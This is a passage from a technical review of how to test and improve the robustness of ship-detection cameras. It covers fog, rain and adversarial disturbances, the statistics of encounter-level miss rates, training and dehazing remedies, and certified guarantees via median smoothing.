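The loss rate is based on the same logic as the unpatched control in the patch tests. Like rmAP50, it can make a poor detector look robust, so the tester has to report clean recall with it.

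A second paired measure is first-failure severity, the lowest disturbance strength at which the detector loses the vessel. The tester finds it by increasing the disturbance in small steps. With one value per vessel, the tester can then calculate the share of vessels first lost at or below any given strength.

### First failures in road scenes

Pettersen and Zhu (2026), in *Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles in Adverse Weather Conditions*, applied this idea to road scenes. They took 100 images, 60 from dashboard cameras and 40 from COCO, and added seven simulated conditions in steps of 2.5% of full strength. For each image *x* and condition *φ*, the first failure coefficient is

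*FFC(x) = min { i : M(φ(x, i)) differs from M(x) }*

where *M* is the detector and *i* the strength, from 0 to 1. The table shows the average over the images for four detectors, in per cent of full strength. A higher figure means that the detector held out longer.

| Condition | Faster R-CNN | YOLOv11s | YOLOv5s | Detectron2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 70.0 | 61.1 | 59.0 | 54.2 |
| Rain | 62.1 | 40.2 | 39.4 | 40.4 |
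| Snow | 36.5 | 15.1 | 19.3 | 12.5 |
| Shadow | 51.2 | 19.5 | 20.2 | 10.4 |
| Sun flare | 84.4 | 52.7 | 50.4 | 54.5 |
| Brighter | 100.0 | 25.0 | 24.0 | 16.5 |
| Darker | 98.8 | 90.5 | 88.6 | 88.5 |
| All seven | 71.9 | 43.5 | 43.0 | 39.6 |

Faster R-CNN, the oldest design tested, did best in every condition. The half-point gap between the two YOLO versions is probably too small to be meaningful with 100 images.

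Pettersen and Zhu treat 70% fog, the average strength at which Faster R-CNN first fails, as the limit above which it would be dangerous to rely on the detector. This limit seems too high. If the first failures spread evenly around the average, about half the images fail below the limit, and with a standard deviation of 18 percentage points, about one in six fails below 52%. Pettersen and Zhu suggest taking the standard deviation into account. A better limit would be the strength at which the detector has lost, say, 1% of the vessels, but in a test of 100 images that figure would depend on a single image.

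The method also counts only the best-recognised object in each picture. At sea, this would usually be the largest ship, so the detector could miss a dinghy beside it without affecting the result. A failure can also be a changed class or a displaced box, so the table's figures include more than missed vessels.

In snow, the average confidence of all four detectors dropped sharply at the first 2.5% step, then rose as the snow got heavier. Pettersen and Zhu attribute this pattern to the software that draws the snow. The pattern means that an object lost in light snow may reappear in heavier snow, so the first failure need not be the point after which the detector always fails. A tester who saves time by trying 50% first, then 25% or 75%, and so on, could miss an early failure.

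Finally, "70% fog" is a setting in an image-editing program and has no unit. Pettersen and Zhu want fog settings matched to visibility in metres, and rain settings to millimetres per hour. Feng and colleagues have already done part of this work for ships by rendering haze images, which a tester could use to record the visibility in metres at which the detector first misses each ship.

In a second experiment, Pettersen and Zhu compared four versions of a detector that finds cones on a racetrack. Extra training with simulated weather raised the average first failure over all conditions from 83.9% to 89.6%. But the average obscures a loss in snow, where the original version reached 72.4% and the best retrained version only 69.7%.

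### Tests that need no labels

All the measures so far, apart from first failures as Pettersen and Zhu define them, require someone to draw the true boxes. Metamorphic testing avoids this. The tester makes a harmless change *T* to an image *x* and checks whether the detections *D* change only as they should:

*D(T(x)) = T(D(x))*

The detector's boxes should stay where they are when the picture is made slightly brighter, and should move ten pixels to the left when the picture is shifted by that amount. Checking this doesn't require knowing what is really in the picture, so a shipping company could run the test on months of unlabelled video.

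*Metamorphic Testing for Object Detection Systems* (Wang, 2019) presents MetaOD, a tool that inserts an extra object into a picture and checks whether the other detections stay the same. MetaOD found tens of thousands of errors in four commercial detection services and four freely available models. Rosenfeld and colleagues ran the same kind of test when they pasted an elephant into a picture of a living room.

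A tester can also search for the smallest image change that makes a model fail. Yousaf, Arrieta and colleagues (2026) did this with DNV, a company that certifies ships, in *Search-Based Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Models in Autonomous Underwater Robotic Software*. They used 30 underwater photographs to test two models that describe pictures in words or match them to words, not a vessel detector. Their software searches for combinations of up to six changes, including a rotation of at most 5 degrees and a sideways shift of at most 3%, that alter the image as little as possible and the model's answer as much as possible. They report that this search found failures more effectively than random trials overall, although random trials did better on several photographs for one of the models.

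Combining image changes makes sense at sea, where a rolling ship tilts and shifts the picture at the same time. But the changes must leave the boat visible, so a test can include thin haze but not fog that hides the boat.

The test doesn't count a vessel as a failure if the detector misses it both before and after the change, so a detector that finds nothing would get a perfect result. A box that disappears may also have been a false alarm around a wave crest, in which case losing it is an improvement. Someone therefore has to look at the failures, but if 2% of 10,000 frames fail, that means checking 200 frames instead of labelling all 10,000.

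Video allows a similar check without extra work, since a vessel doesn't vanish for a tenth of a second. *Analysis and a Solution of Momentarily Missed Detection for Anchor-based Object Detectors* (2019) flags a frame if the object scores at least 0.5 in the frames before and after it, but in the frame itself scores below 0.6 and at most 90% of its score in the previous frame. A dip from 0.65 to 0.58 meets these conditions even though a threshold of 0.5 would keep the box. To count only real misses, a tester can use the ship's own threshold instead.

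### From frames to encounters

A single missed frame doesn't cause a collision, so the miss rate per frame has to be converted into a measure based on encounters. An encounter is one approach to one vessel, usually lasting hundreds of frames. *Checklist to Define the Identification of TP, FP, and FN Object Detections* (2023), written for automated driving, advises testers to decide beforehand whether a single missed frame in the middle of a track counts as a miss.

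Suppose a detector misses a vessel in 20% of frames. If the misses are independent of each other, the probability of missing five given frames in a row is

*0.2⁵ = 0.00032*

or about one in 3,000. Now suppose that one encounter in ten takes place in fog, where the detector misses 95% of frames, and that it misses 11.7% of frames in the other nine. The average is still 20%, but the probability of five misses in a row becomes

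*0.1 × 0.95⁵ + 0.9 × 0.117⁵ = 0.077*

which is about 240 times as high. Nearly all of it comes from the fog.

At ten frames a second, five frames last only half a second. For longer gaps, the assumption of independence is even more misleading. If each frame had an independent 20% chance of a miss, fifty misses in a row, or five seconds, would practically never happen. In the fog example, the probability is 0.0077, or about one in 130.

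Splitting the frames by condition removes only some of this error. *The missing link* (2021), a paper on safety arguments for automated driving, explains that errors caused by falling rain or snow may be independent from frame to frame because the drops and flakes move, whereas errors caused by the reflective surface of an oncoming car are not, because the surface stays the same. At sea, a white hull against a bright horizon might cause the second kind of error for minutes at a time.

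The simplest measure of this persistence is the probability that a missed frame is followed by another. If a detector misses 20% of frames overall and this probability is 90%, the average gap lasts ten frames, and the probability of missing five given frames in a row is 0.2 × 0.9⁴ = 0.13. If misses were independent, the average gap would last 1.25 frames. Two detectors with the same recall can differ this much, so video tests should report gap length as well as recall. Many trackers rely on independence, although *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) notes that detections close together in time are highly correlated.

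Gap length also directly affects collisions, at least in simulated driving. In *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), a simulated car followed another car and failed to detect it at random. The share of runs without a collision rose as the car ahead was detected in more frames, but only up to about 75% of frames. Gap length had a much greater effect. Ships have more time to react than cars, so the 75% figure probably doesn't apply to them.

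The longest detection gap a vehicle can safely have depends on its tracker and its speed. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a case where the tracker drops a stopped car after nine misses in a row, and five more misses lead to a crash. A marine tester could calculate a similar limit for each ship. An encounter then counts as missed if the detector has not found the other vessel by the distance at which the ship must begin to turn, or if it later loses the vessel for longer than the limit.

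### From an encounter target to a frame target

Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, works in the opposite direction, from the encounter to the single image. His example is an aircraft on the ground that must recognise a "no entry" sign. The safety analysis allows the system to miss the sign in at most 2 of 10,000 taxi operations. The detector gets 12 images of the sign, and the system accepts the detection if at least 6 of the 12 show it. A failure therefore takes at least 7 misses. If each image is missed independently with probability *p*, the probability of failure is

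*P = Σ C(12, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ᵏ, for k = 7 to 12*

where *C*(12, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* images out of 12. This equals the target at *p* = 0.124, and Pai sets the requirement at 0.1 to leave a margin.

A detector can miss one image in ten and still meet a target of missing 2 signs in 10,000, but this assumes that its misses are independent from one image to the next. Suppose glare hides 1% of signs almost completely, so that the detector misses them in 95% of images, and that it misses the other signs in 9.1% of images. It still misses only 10% of images overall, but it now fails on about 1% of signs, which is 50 times the target.

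Pai knows that the images are correlated. He argues that the calculation is good enough for setting requirements but that testers cannot use it to verify them, and he keeps the limit per taxi operation as a separate requirement. For a ship, the glare example is a strong reason to test the limit per encounter directly, because meeting the limit per image is weak evidence of meeting the limit per encounter.

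### How many encounters are enough

If a detector misses none of *n* independent encounters, the true miss rate may still be above zero. The usual upper limit is the rate *p* at which a perfect result would have had only a 5% chance:

*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n*

If a detector misses no vessels in 300 encounters, the 95% upper limit on its miss rate is about 1%. To lower that limit to 0.1%, a tester needs about 3,000 encounters without a miss, and to lower it to Pai's 2 in 10,000, the tester needs about 15,000. If the detector misses the vessel in one encounter, the number of encounters needed for a limit of 1% rises from 300 to about 470.

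Thousands of frames from one encounter do not help much, because they show the same vessel in the same light. Statisticians estimate the effect with a correlation *ρ* between frames of the same encounter. With *N* frames in all and *m* frames per encounter, the test is worth about

*N / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)*

independent frames. Twenty encounters of 500 frames each give 10,000 frames. If *ρ* is 0.5, they are worth about 40.

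Pai calculates that estimating a miss rate per image to within 1.2 percentage points, with a 0.1% chance of being wrong, requires 26,393 independent images. His formula makes no assumption about the distribution of the data, so it tends to overestimate the number of images needed. However, correlated video frames would not meet its requirement of independence, no matter how many there were.

Marine datasets contain far fewer independent trials than images. The labelled images of the Singapore Maritime Dataset come from only 36 videos. If each video counts as one trial, a detector that never failed on any of them could still have a failure rate of up to about 8%. FVessel, another dataset in the survey by Jungbauer and colleagues, has 7,625 images from 26 videos, which gives a limit of 11%. Counting each of its 107 ships as a trial would lower the limit to about 3%, but ships in the same video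 share the same weather. A harbour dataset in the same survey has 48,966 images from ten viewpoints, recorded on 73 days. It offers at most 73 trials for anything that depends on the weather, and fewer if the same weather lasted for several days.

Adding simulated fog to 300 clear photographs produces foggy images of 300 different scenes, but they all use the same fog formula, so any error in the formula affects every image.

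### Weighting by operating conditions

A test should include plenty of fog, because that is where detectors fail. But the share of fog in the test then differs from the share the ship will meet, so the tester has to measure the miss rate *m* in each condition *c* and weight it by the share *w* of encounters that occur in that condition:

*M = Σ w(c) · m(c)*

Pai defines the failure probability of a model in the same way, as the sum of the probabilities of all the inputs on which it fails. Here is an invented example for a ferry:

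| Condition | Share of encounters | Encounters missed | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 90% | 0.1% | 0.09% |
| Rain | 8% | 1% | 0.08% |
| Fog | 2% | 30% | 0.60% |
| Total | 100% | | 0.77% |

Fog causes more than three quarters of the misses, although only one encounter in 50 takes place in fog. A test with equal numbers of clear, rainy and foggy encounters would have given a miss rate of 10.4%, which no real route would have. On a route where only 0.2% of encounters take place in fog and clear weather makes up the difference, the same detector would have a miss rate of 0.23%. The miss rate therefore applies to a detector on a particular route, and it changes if the ferry moves to another route or the season brings more fog.

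On the less foggy route, the detector would meet an overall limit of 0.5% even though it misses 30% of vessels in fog. On a foggy morning with ten encounters, the ferry should expect to miss three vessels, and the chance of missing none is under 3%. The crews of the other vessels can't see well either, so a miss is more likely to end in a collision than in clear weather. A rare but severe condition therefore needs its own limit, or the ship needs a rule against relying on the camera in that condition.

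To show that the detector misses fewer than 5% of encounters in fog, a tester needs about 60 foggy encounters without a miss. If fog accounts for 0.2% of encounters, the boat would need about 30,000 encounters in ordinary service to get that many. It is quicker to send the boat to a foggy estuary, count the misses there, and take the weights from weather and traffic records for the ship's own route.

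## Training and image processing that reduce misses

The easiest way to reduce misses is to lower the detection threshold, which means changing one number. In an invented example, a tester runs a detector on 1,000 frames containing 200 vessels.

| Threshold | Vessels found | False alarms | Extra false alarms per extra vessel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 150 | 20 | |
| 0.40 | 162 | 44 | 2 |
| 0.30 | 170 | 108 | 8 |
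| 0.20 | 174 | 268 | 40 |
| 0.10 | 176 | 868 | 300 |

Lowering the threshold adds two false alarms for each of the first 12 extra vessels detected, and 300 for each of the last two. If one miss is as bad as 19 false alarms, the ratio in the earlier example, the threshold should go down to 0.30 but not to 0.20. Even at 0.10, the detector misses 24 vessels because their boxes score below 0.10 or it never formed boxes for them.

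At ten frames a second, a threshold of 0.30 gives about one false alarm per second. Most would disappear in the next frame, and a tracker would ignore them. If one in a thousand lasted long enough to look like a vessel, the ship would get about four false contacts an hour. At a threshold of 0.10, it would get about 31.

A ship that steers itself might slow down or turn for each false detection. This wastes time and fuel, and it can be dangerous in traffic because COLREG requires one of two crossing vessels to keep its course and speed so that the other can plan around it. On a crewed ship, the crew would more likely start ignoring the alarms.

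A lower threshold also helps against some deliberate attacks. *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (2026) measured this on images of people. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.1 reduced the attacks' success rate from 61.9% to 34.7% for the detector RT-DETRv2, but only from 78.3% to 67.2% for YOLO11s. These rates do not include the false alarms that a lower threshold adds.

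### Training on corrupted images

Lowering the threshold recovers only boats that the detector has already given a low score. To raise the scores, developers can train the detector on the conditions it will meet, replacing some of the clear training images with foggy, noisy or blurred copies. They can make these copies with the formulas for haze, rain, snow and darkness given earlier. Liu and colleagues also describe generative networks that learn from photographs how to turn a clear scene into a rainy or foggy one.

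Nabahirwa, Song and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on the Robustness of YOLO Models*, tested how much corruption to add to training images. They trained the detector YOLOv12m three times, each with a different share of noisy images. The images show sea urchins, sea cucumbers, scallops and starfish under water, so the results are only indirect evidence about detecting ships.

| Training images | Recall, original images | Recall, noisy images |
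|---|---|---|
| No added noise | 69.0% | 24.1% |
| 10% noisy | 68.5% | 44.7% |
| 66% noisy | 62.4% | 41.3% |

When 10% of the training images were noisy, recall under noise nearly doubled and recall on the original images hardly changed. Precision under noise also rose, from 59.7% to 67.9%, so the detector did not find more animals simply by reporting more boxes. Training with the larger share of noisy images gave worse results on both noisy and original images. Even the best version missed more than half of the animals in noisy images. The size of the gain is uncertain because the paper gives two different mAP50 scores under noise for the detector trained without noise, 19.2 and 29.2.

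In *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog*, Pouladi, Ahsani and colleagues (2026) trained YOLO11 detectors to find small drones against the sky, a task that resembles finding a distant boat near the horizon. As the fog thickened, recall fell much more than precision, so the errors were mostly missed drones rather than false detections. Replacing 30% to 100% of the training images with foggy copies prevented most of this loss, and the exact share mattered less than including fog at all.

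Chen (2025), in *Efficient and Adaptive Object Detection Systems for Maritime Mobile Environments*, added simulated rain and haze to the Singapore Maritime Dataset. The mAP of a YOLOv5 detector trained on the original images fell from 54.2 to 6.4 in the rain and 14.7 in the haze. Detectors trained on rainy or hazy images did much better in the same weather.

### Gains that do not carry over

Training a detector on noisy images may not help it in haze. Noise spoils fine detail but leaves large shapes intact, so training with noise probably teaches the network to average over wider areas. Haze also lowers the contrast of large shapes, and averaging does not restore it. Wider averaging could make a boat a few pixels across harder to detect by blending it with the surrounding water. Pettersen and Zhu's racetrack detector, described in the previous section, became more robust on average after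 training with simulated weather but slightly less robust in snow.

For this reason, developers cannot use the same corruptions both to train a detector and to verify it. A detector trained on one program's fog may learn features peculiar to that program, such as an even grey veil, and then score well on every test that uses it. Pouladi and colleagues trained and tested with the same fog formula at the same five strengths. Nabahirwa and colleagues used random grain and black and white specks in both training and testing, although at different strengths. These results show that detectors can learn to handle the disturbances they were trained on, but the results are weak evidence about real fog or a real sensor at dusk.

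The corruptions used to test a detector must differ from its training corruptions in more than name. Uniform fog and a loss of contrast are nearly the same calculation, as the fog results on SeaShips showed, so a developer who trains on contrast changes and verifies on uniform fog is testing the detector on something very close to its training data. The test scenes must also differ from the training scenes, because neighbouring video frames are almost identical.

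A sound plan would reserve some corruptions for verification from the start, make them with different software, and add recordings of real weather. If the developers retrain the detector to fix its failures on these images, the images become part of development and the final test needs new ones.

Chen tested the detectors on real weather, using ten rainy and ten hazy videos filmed on board ships. The detectors trained on bad weather had average confidence scores about 1.3 times as high as those of the original detectors. This test does not depend on the simulator, but it measures average confidence rather than recall, and the average can rise when a detector misses boats with low scores. If one detector finds four boats with scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.3, its average is 0.6. A detector that finds only the first two misses half of the boats but averages 0.85.

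### Adversarial training

Random corruptions rarely hit a detector's weakest point. Adversarial training searches for that point in every training image:

*minimise over θ the average of [ max L(x + δ, y, θ) ], with |δᵢ| ≤ ε*

*θ* stands for the network's weights, and the other symbols mean the same as in the attack described earlier. The inner part is that attack, usually run with projected gradient descent. The outer part keeps the altered image fixed and adjusts the weights to lower the loss on it. Training alternates between the two, so each new attack is computed against the network's current weights.

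The search slows training. Each search step takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step, because both run the network forwards and then backwards. With ten search steps per image, training takes about 11 times as long, so a one-day run takes about 11 days. Faster variants exist, and the finished detector runs at its normal speed.

Training a network to resist small image changes also reduces its accuracy on unaltered images. In *VanillaBench* (2026), image classifiers trained to resist changes of up to four grey levels correctly classified 50–84% of unaltered ImageNet photographs and 26–64% of attacked ones. The benchmark also compared robust networks with ordinary ones of the same design and found a substantial loss. These figures do not predict the loss for a ship's detector, because finding a small boat is a different task from naming the main object in a photograph. *SemSegBench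 & DetecBench* (2025) provides software for testing detectors under both attacks and common corruptions, which could be used to compare robust and ordinary detectors.

*LipSSD* (2026) warns that adversarial training for detectors usually depends on one kind of attack, one size limit and one definition of the loss, so the protection may not extend to other attacks. Adversarial training also lacks the guarantee that some smoothing methods give.

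Results on ships are limited. *RAFS-Net* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports a 9.1% gain in mAP on a benchmark of attacked ship images. Walter and colleagues found that adding patched images, which made up about 10% of the training data, slightly lowered their marine detector's normal accuracy. A detector that raises all its scores would appear to resist attack but would also report more false alarms, so a tester needs to check more than the scores it gives real vessels. *ARMOR* (2026), which tests a defence on aerial images of cars, therefore reports both average precision and average confidence.

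Adversarial training is unlikely to prevent many misses caused by weather. In the earlier haze example, the hull lost 23 grey levels of contrast at a quarter of a mile. An attack limited to eight levels per pixel can change the contrast between hull and background by at most 16, so even that fairly thin haze lies outside the range of changes the detector trained on. An operator who worries mainly about fog would do better to use the computing time to train on foggy images.

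### Restoring the image before detection

Another approach is to restore images before detection, without changing the detector. In 2023, *Vision-Based Autonomous Navigation for Unmanned Surface Vessel in Extreme Marine Conditions* used a generative network to clean up images before passing them to YOLOv5. It tested this only in simulation, on images from a craft in fog and sandstorms, and reported better results than existing dehazing methods. Later studies compared image restoration with retraining the detector.

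The simplest dehazing reverses the haze formula. The software estimates the haze brightness *A* and the fraction *t* of light that gets through, then computes

*f = (g − A(1 − t)) / t*

Dividing by *t* stretches the contrast. With *t* = 0.14, it restores a hull's contrast from the 8 or 9 grey levels left by haze to the original 60. But it also amplifies sensor noise, from five levels to about 35. The image looks clearer to a person, but the hull stands out from the noise no better than before.

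Low-light enhancement has the same problem. In the earlier example, darkness reduced the difference between hull and water from 51 levels to 14. Taking the cube root of every brightness value reverses the darkening and restores the 51-level difference, but it also amplifies one level of noise to about eight levels on the hull and two on the water.

Restoration can still help a detector trained only on clear images, because it makes the input look more like the training data. A detector trained on fog should therefore gain less. Pouladi and colleagues tested both cases. The table shows tracking results for one video in the thickest simulated fog, with the same tracker throughout. A score of 1 is perfect, and misses, false alarms and confused identities all lower it.

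| Detector | Training images | Foggy video | Restored video |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11n | Clear only | 0.00 | 0.28 |
| YOLO11n | Half foggy | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| YOLO11n | All foggy | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| YOLO11s | Clear only | 0.00 | 0.64 |
| YOLO11s | Half foggy | 0.58 | 0.11 |
| YOLO11s | All foggy | 0.77 | 0.76 |

Restoration greatly improved the results of both detectors trained on clear images. It did little for most of those trained on foggy images, and made one much worse. The scores change in steps of about 1/83, so the video probably has only 83 labelled frames, and the differences between single rows may not hold elsewhere. Across all their tests, however, Pouladi and colleagues found training with fog more reliable than restoration. *Remote Sensing Image Dehazing* (2026), a review that includes a test on drone images, likewise found that the choice of dehazing method mattered much less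 once the detector had trained on dehazed images.

### Looking better and being detected better

Feng and colleagues ran six dehazing methods on their simulated ship images and passed the output images to the same YOLO11 detector as before. The table shows the detector's mAP50 without dehazing and with two of the methods.

| Visibility | No dehazing | IPC | SGIF-PFF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 m | 7.8 | 31.4 | 7.4 |
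| 500 m | 15.6 | 45.1 | 25.3 |
| 800 m | 42.4 | 58.8 | 43.4 |
| 2,000 m | 58.7 | 68.1 | 65.2 |
| 4,000 m | 69.5 | 70.3 | 73.3 |

Across all six methods and 11 levels of visibility, dehazing raised mAP50 in 62 of 66 cases and lowered it in three. The usual measures of image quality did not predict these gains well. Some penalise a colour shift that hardly affects detection. Another gave a dehazed image with 1,300 metres of visibility almost as high a score as an untreated one with 3,000 metres, although distant ships were still much harder to see in the dehazed image.

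Feng and colleagues report that at a visibility of 800 metres, IPC raises mAP50 to the level that untreated images reach at a visibility of 2,009 metres, and they suggest that traffic authorities could relax restrictions on this basis. That would be unsafe because, at 800 metres of visibility, a ship two kilometres away keeps less than a ten-thousandth of its contrast. This is far below one grey level, and no software can recover the ship from the image. Most of the gain must come from nearer ships, so matching the mAP50 of a clearer day does not mean that ships can be detected as far away.

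Chen got a less favourable result on the Singapore images. Removing simulated rain before detection raised mAP slightly, but removing simulated haze lowered it, which Chen attributes to excessive sharpening. The two studies used different dehazing software and different simulated haze, so there is no general answer to whether dehazing helps a marine detector. Each combination of restoration method and detector needs its own test, preferably one that reports recall.

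In an underwater study, Nabahirwa and colleagues found that raising the contrast by 20% and sharpening the edges lowered recall from 69.0% to 56.7%, even though it makes underwater images look clearer. Enhancing the images with a neural network designed for underwater images raised recall to 75.9%. When they adapted the detector to the enhanced images, its recall on the original images fell to 59.5%, so such a system would depend on the enhancement working at all times.

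### How processing can erase a boat

Restoration software often removes grain and thin streaks, and a distant boat can look like either. A median filter replaces each pixel with the middle value of the three-by-three block around it. A bright boat measuring two by two pixels fills at most four of the nine pixels in any block, so the middle value always comes from the water and the boat disappears. A mast one pixel wide disappears too, while a ship 100 pixels long loses only its corners. Neural networks are less crude, but one trained to remove short white streaks of rain might also remove a small white hull.

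Compression can have the same effect. Some defences compress an image before detection to round away an attacker's fine changes. JPEG represents each 8×8-pixel block as a weighted sum of 64 patterns and rounds the weights. A 2×2-pixel boat that differs from the water by nine grey levels changes each weight by less than eight. If the encoder rounds to multiples of 16 and the water is uniform, the boat vanishes, or at most the whole block becomes slightly lighter or darker. Milder compression does less harm, as the SeaShips results showed, but it also removes less of an attack.

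A classic dehazing method assumes that every small area of a clear image contains some very dark pixels. Feng and colleagues point out that bright, reflective water has none, so the method misjudges the haze there and produces artefacts.

Restoration can also do harm in good weather. *From Fog to Failure* (2025) found that dehazing clear images worsened detection and that the extra stage added delay. It suggests dehazing only when the image needs it, which requires software that can assess the weather.

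### A detector for each kind of weather

Chen's system classifies each image as fair, rainy or hazy, then runs a detector trained for that weather. In simulated rain and haze, these specialised detectors had a higher mAP than the original detectors, with or without rain and haze removal. They ran no slower than the originals because only one runs at a time. On a small on-board computer, the YOLOv5 version took 232 milliseconds per image, or about four images a second.

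The comparison lacked a detector trained on all three kinds of weather, so the gain may come from training on bad weather, and specialisation may add little. The drone results also suggest this, because detectors trained on a mixture of clear and foggy images did well on both.

When the classifier misjudges the weather, the image goes to the wrong detector. Chen's classifier recognised 96.0% of fair, 95.5% of rainy and 94.4% of hazy images. Suppose the haze detector finds 80% of vessels in haze and the fair-weather detector finds 30%. If every misjudged hazy image goes to the fair-weather detector, overall recall in haze is

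*0.944 × 80% + 0.056 × 30% = 77.2%*

The loss is under three points if the errors are scattered. But a thin, bright haze misclassified as fair weather may look the same for an hour, and the ship would then run the wrong detector through entire encounters.

The classifier makes more errors in clear weather than in bad weather because clear weather is more common. On the ferry route from the previous section, the weather is clear 90% of the time, rainy 8% and foggy 2%. If frames follow the same shares, the 4% of clear frames that the classifier wrongly sends to the bad-weather detectors make up 3.6% of all frames. The frames it correctly sends to those detectors make up about 10%. More than a quarter of the frames the detectors receive would therefore show clear weather, so they have to work well in clear weather too.

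Chen also notes that the classifier gives only one label per image, although rain and fog often occur together. A ship could run all the detectors and combine their boxes, but three YOLOv5 detectors on that small computer would process only about 1.4 images a second, and their false alarms would add up. Training one detector on mixed weather avoids both the classifier and the extra computation, so it is the more sensible starting point.

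### The remedies side by side

| Remedy | Disturbance addressed | Measured gain | Cost | Evidence at sea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold | Anything that weakens a score without removing the box | Successful attacks on RT-DETRv2 fell from 61.9% to 34.7% | More false alarms | Indirect: images of people |
| Training on corrupted images | The corruptions used, perhaps similar ones | Recall under noise rose from 24.1% to 44.7% | Too much corruption lowers clean recall | Noise figures from underwater; marine tests with simulated rain and haze |
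| Adversarial training | Attacks like those used in training | 9.1% in mAP | Lower clean accuracy; about 11 times the training computation with ten search steps | Attacked ship images |
| Dehazing | Haze, mainly for detectors trained on clear images | mAP50 rose from 42.4 to 58.8 at 800 m with the best method | Delay, harm to clear images, possible loss of small boats | Simulated haze, with conflicting results |
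| Rain removal | Rain streaks | Slight rise in mAP | Delay, possible loss of small boats | Simulated rain |
| Learned enhancement | Poor colour and contrast under water | Recall rose from 69.0% to 75.9% | An extra network to run | Indirect: underwater images |
| Weather-specific detectors | The weather each detector trained on | Highest mAP of the three methods compared in rain and haze | Several detectors to maintain, errors when the weather is misjudged | Simulated weather, plus 20 real videos scored by confidence |

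## Mathematical guarantees against missed detections

The gains in the table above come from tests, and an attack search can cover only a tiny fraction of the possible changes to an image. A colour image of 640 by 640 pixels has 1,228,800 values. If each value can stay the same or move up or down by one grey level, the number of possible images has more than 586,000 digits.

A certified bound is a mathematical guarantee that no change of a stated kind and size can make the detector miss a particular object in a particular image. *Perception with Guarantees* (2026), a paper on estimating position from camera images, notes that only this local kind of robustness can so far be verified for learned object detectors. A certificate for one harbour photograph does not extend to the next. The share of vessels certified in a test set is therefore an estimate from a sample, like recall.

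### What a certificate for a detector must cover

For a classifier, it is enough to prove that the right class keeps the highest score. For a detector, the proof has to show that

*for every permitted image x′, some box b has the right class, a score s_b(x′) ≥ τ and an IoU of at least 0.5 with the true box*

where *τ* is the detection threshold. One such box is enough, but it must also survive non-maximum suppression. *LipSSD* names suppression, IoU matching and the prediction of box coordinates as the reasons why such guarantees are hard to obtain.

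Network size is another obstacle. *ROSAR* (2024), a study of object detection in sonar images, calls formal verification infeasible in most cases for networks as large as real detectors and uses attack searches instead.

A yearly competition for verification software includes a simplified YOLO detector. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), the detector takes images of 52 by 52 pixels and forms 845 candidate boxes. The software must prove that at least one box still finds the object with a score above a set threshold. Such a proof comes close to ruling out a miss, but it doesn't cover the suppression step, and the description gives no minimum IoU. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) still uses a much smaller network than the original YOLOv2. If a camera frame 1,920 pixels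 wide were shrunk to 52, a ship 100 pixels long would be less than three pixels long.

### Median smoothing

*Detection as Regression* (Chiang, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) presents a way to certify a full-sized detector without analysing its network. The software makes 2,000 copies of an image and adds different Gaussian noise to each. A second network removes most of the noise from each copy before the detector runs on it. The software then sorts the boxes from each copy into a list by class and position so that, as far as possible, the same entry in every list refers to the same object. For each entry, it takes the median position of each box edge across the copies. These medians are the output of a "smoothed" detector, and the guarantee applies to this detector rather than the original.

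An attacker who changes the image shifts all the noisy copies by the same amount. If the shift is small compared with the noise, the shifted copies are statistically similar to the original ones, so the median cannot move far. It stays between two percentiles of the original outputs:

*Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ) and Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + ε/σ)*

Here *p* is 0.5 for the median, *σ* is the standard deviation of the noise, and *Φ* is the cumulative normal distribution. The size limit *ε* applies to the Euclidean length of the image change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all pixel values, with brightness measured from 0 to 1.

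With *σ* = 0.25 and *ε* = 0.1, the ratio *ε/σ* is 0.4. Since *Φ⁻¹*(0.5) is 0, the two percentiles are *Φ*(−0.4) = 34% and *Φ*(0.4) = 66%. If the left edge of a boat's box is at pixel 199 at the 34th percentile and pixel 201 at the 66th, no permitted change can move the smoothed edge outside that range.

The software does the same for the other three edges, then checks the 16 boxes that combine the extreme positions. For a boat of 10 by 10 pixels whose edges can each move by one pixel, the worst of these boxes measures 8 by 8 and has an IoU of 0.64. If the edges can move by two pixels, the worst IoU is 0.36 and the certificate fails. For a ship of 100 by 100 pixels, the worst IoU at two pixels is still 0.92.

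If the detector finds no box in a copy, the software records infinity for each edge coordinate. If the detector finds a boat in 60% of the copies, the median is finite and the smoothed detector reports the boat, but the 66th percentile is infinite, so there is no certificate. A certificate requires the detector to find the boat in at least 66% of the copies, and slightly more in practice because 2,000 copies only estimate the percentiles.

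This requirement is hard to meet for distant vessels. Noise with *σ* = 0.25 has a standard deviation of 64 grey levels, while the hull one mile away in the earlier haze example stood out by only eight or nine.

### The size of the guarantee

Changing every value in a 640 by 640 colour image by one grey level gives a Euclidean length of

*√1,228,800 / 255 ≈ 4.35*

A limit of 0.1 therefore allows an even change across the image of about a fortieth of a grey level. Chiang and colleagues used a limit of 0.36 in their main experiments, which allows about a twelfth of a grey level and puts the bounds at the 7th and 93rd percentiles. To cover a change of one grey level everywhere with the same percentiles, the noise would need a standard deviation of about 3, which is three times the whole range from black to white.

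The guarantee allows larger changes per pixel when only a few pixels change. A length of 0.36 allows a change of about 19 grey levels in each of the 24 colour values of a boat measuring two by four pixels, provided the rest of the image stays the same. But haze, sensor noise and exposure changes affect the whole frame.

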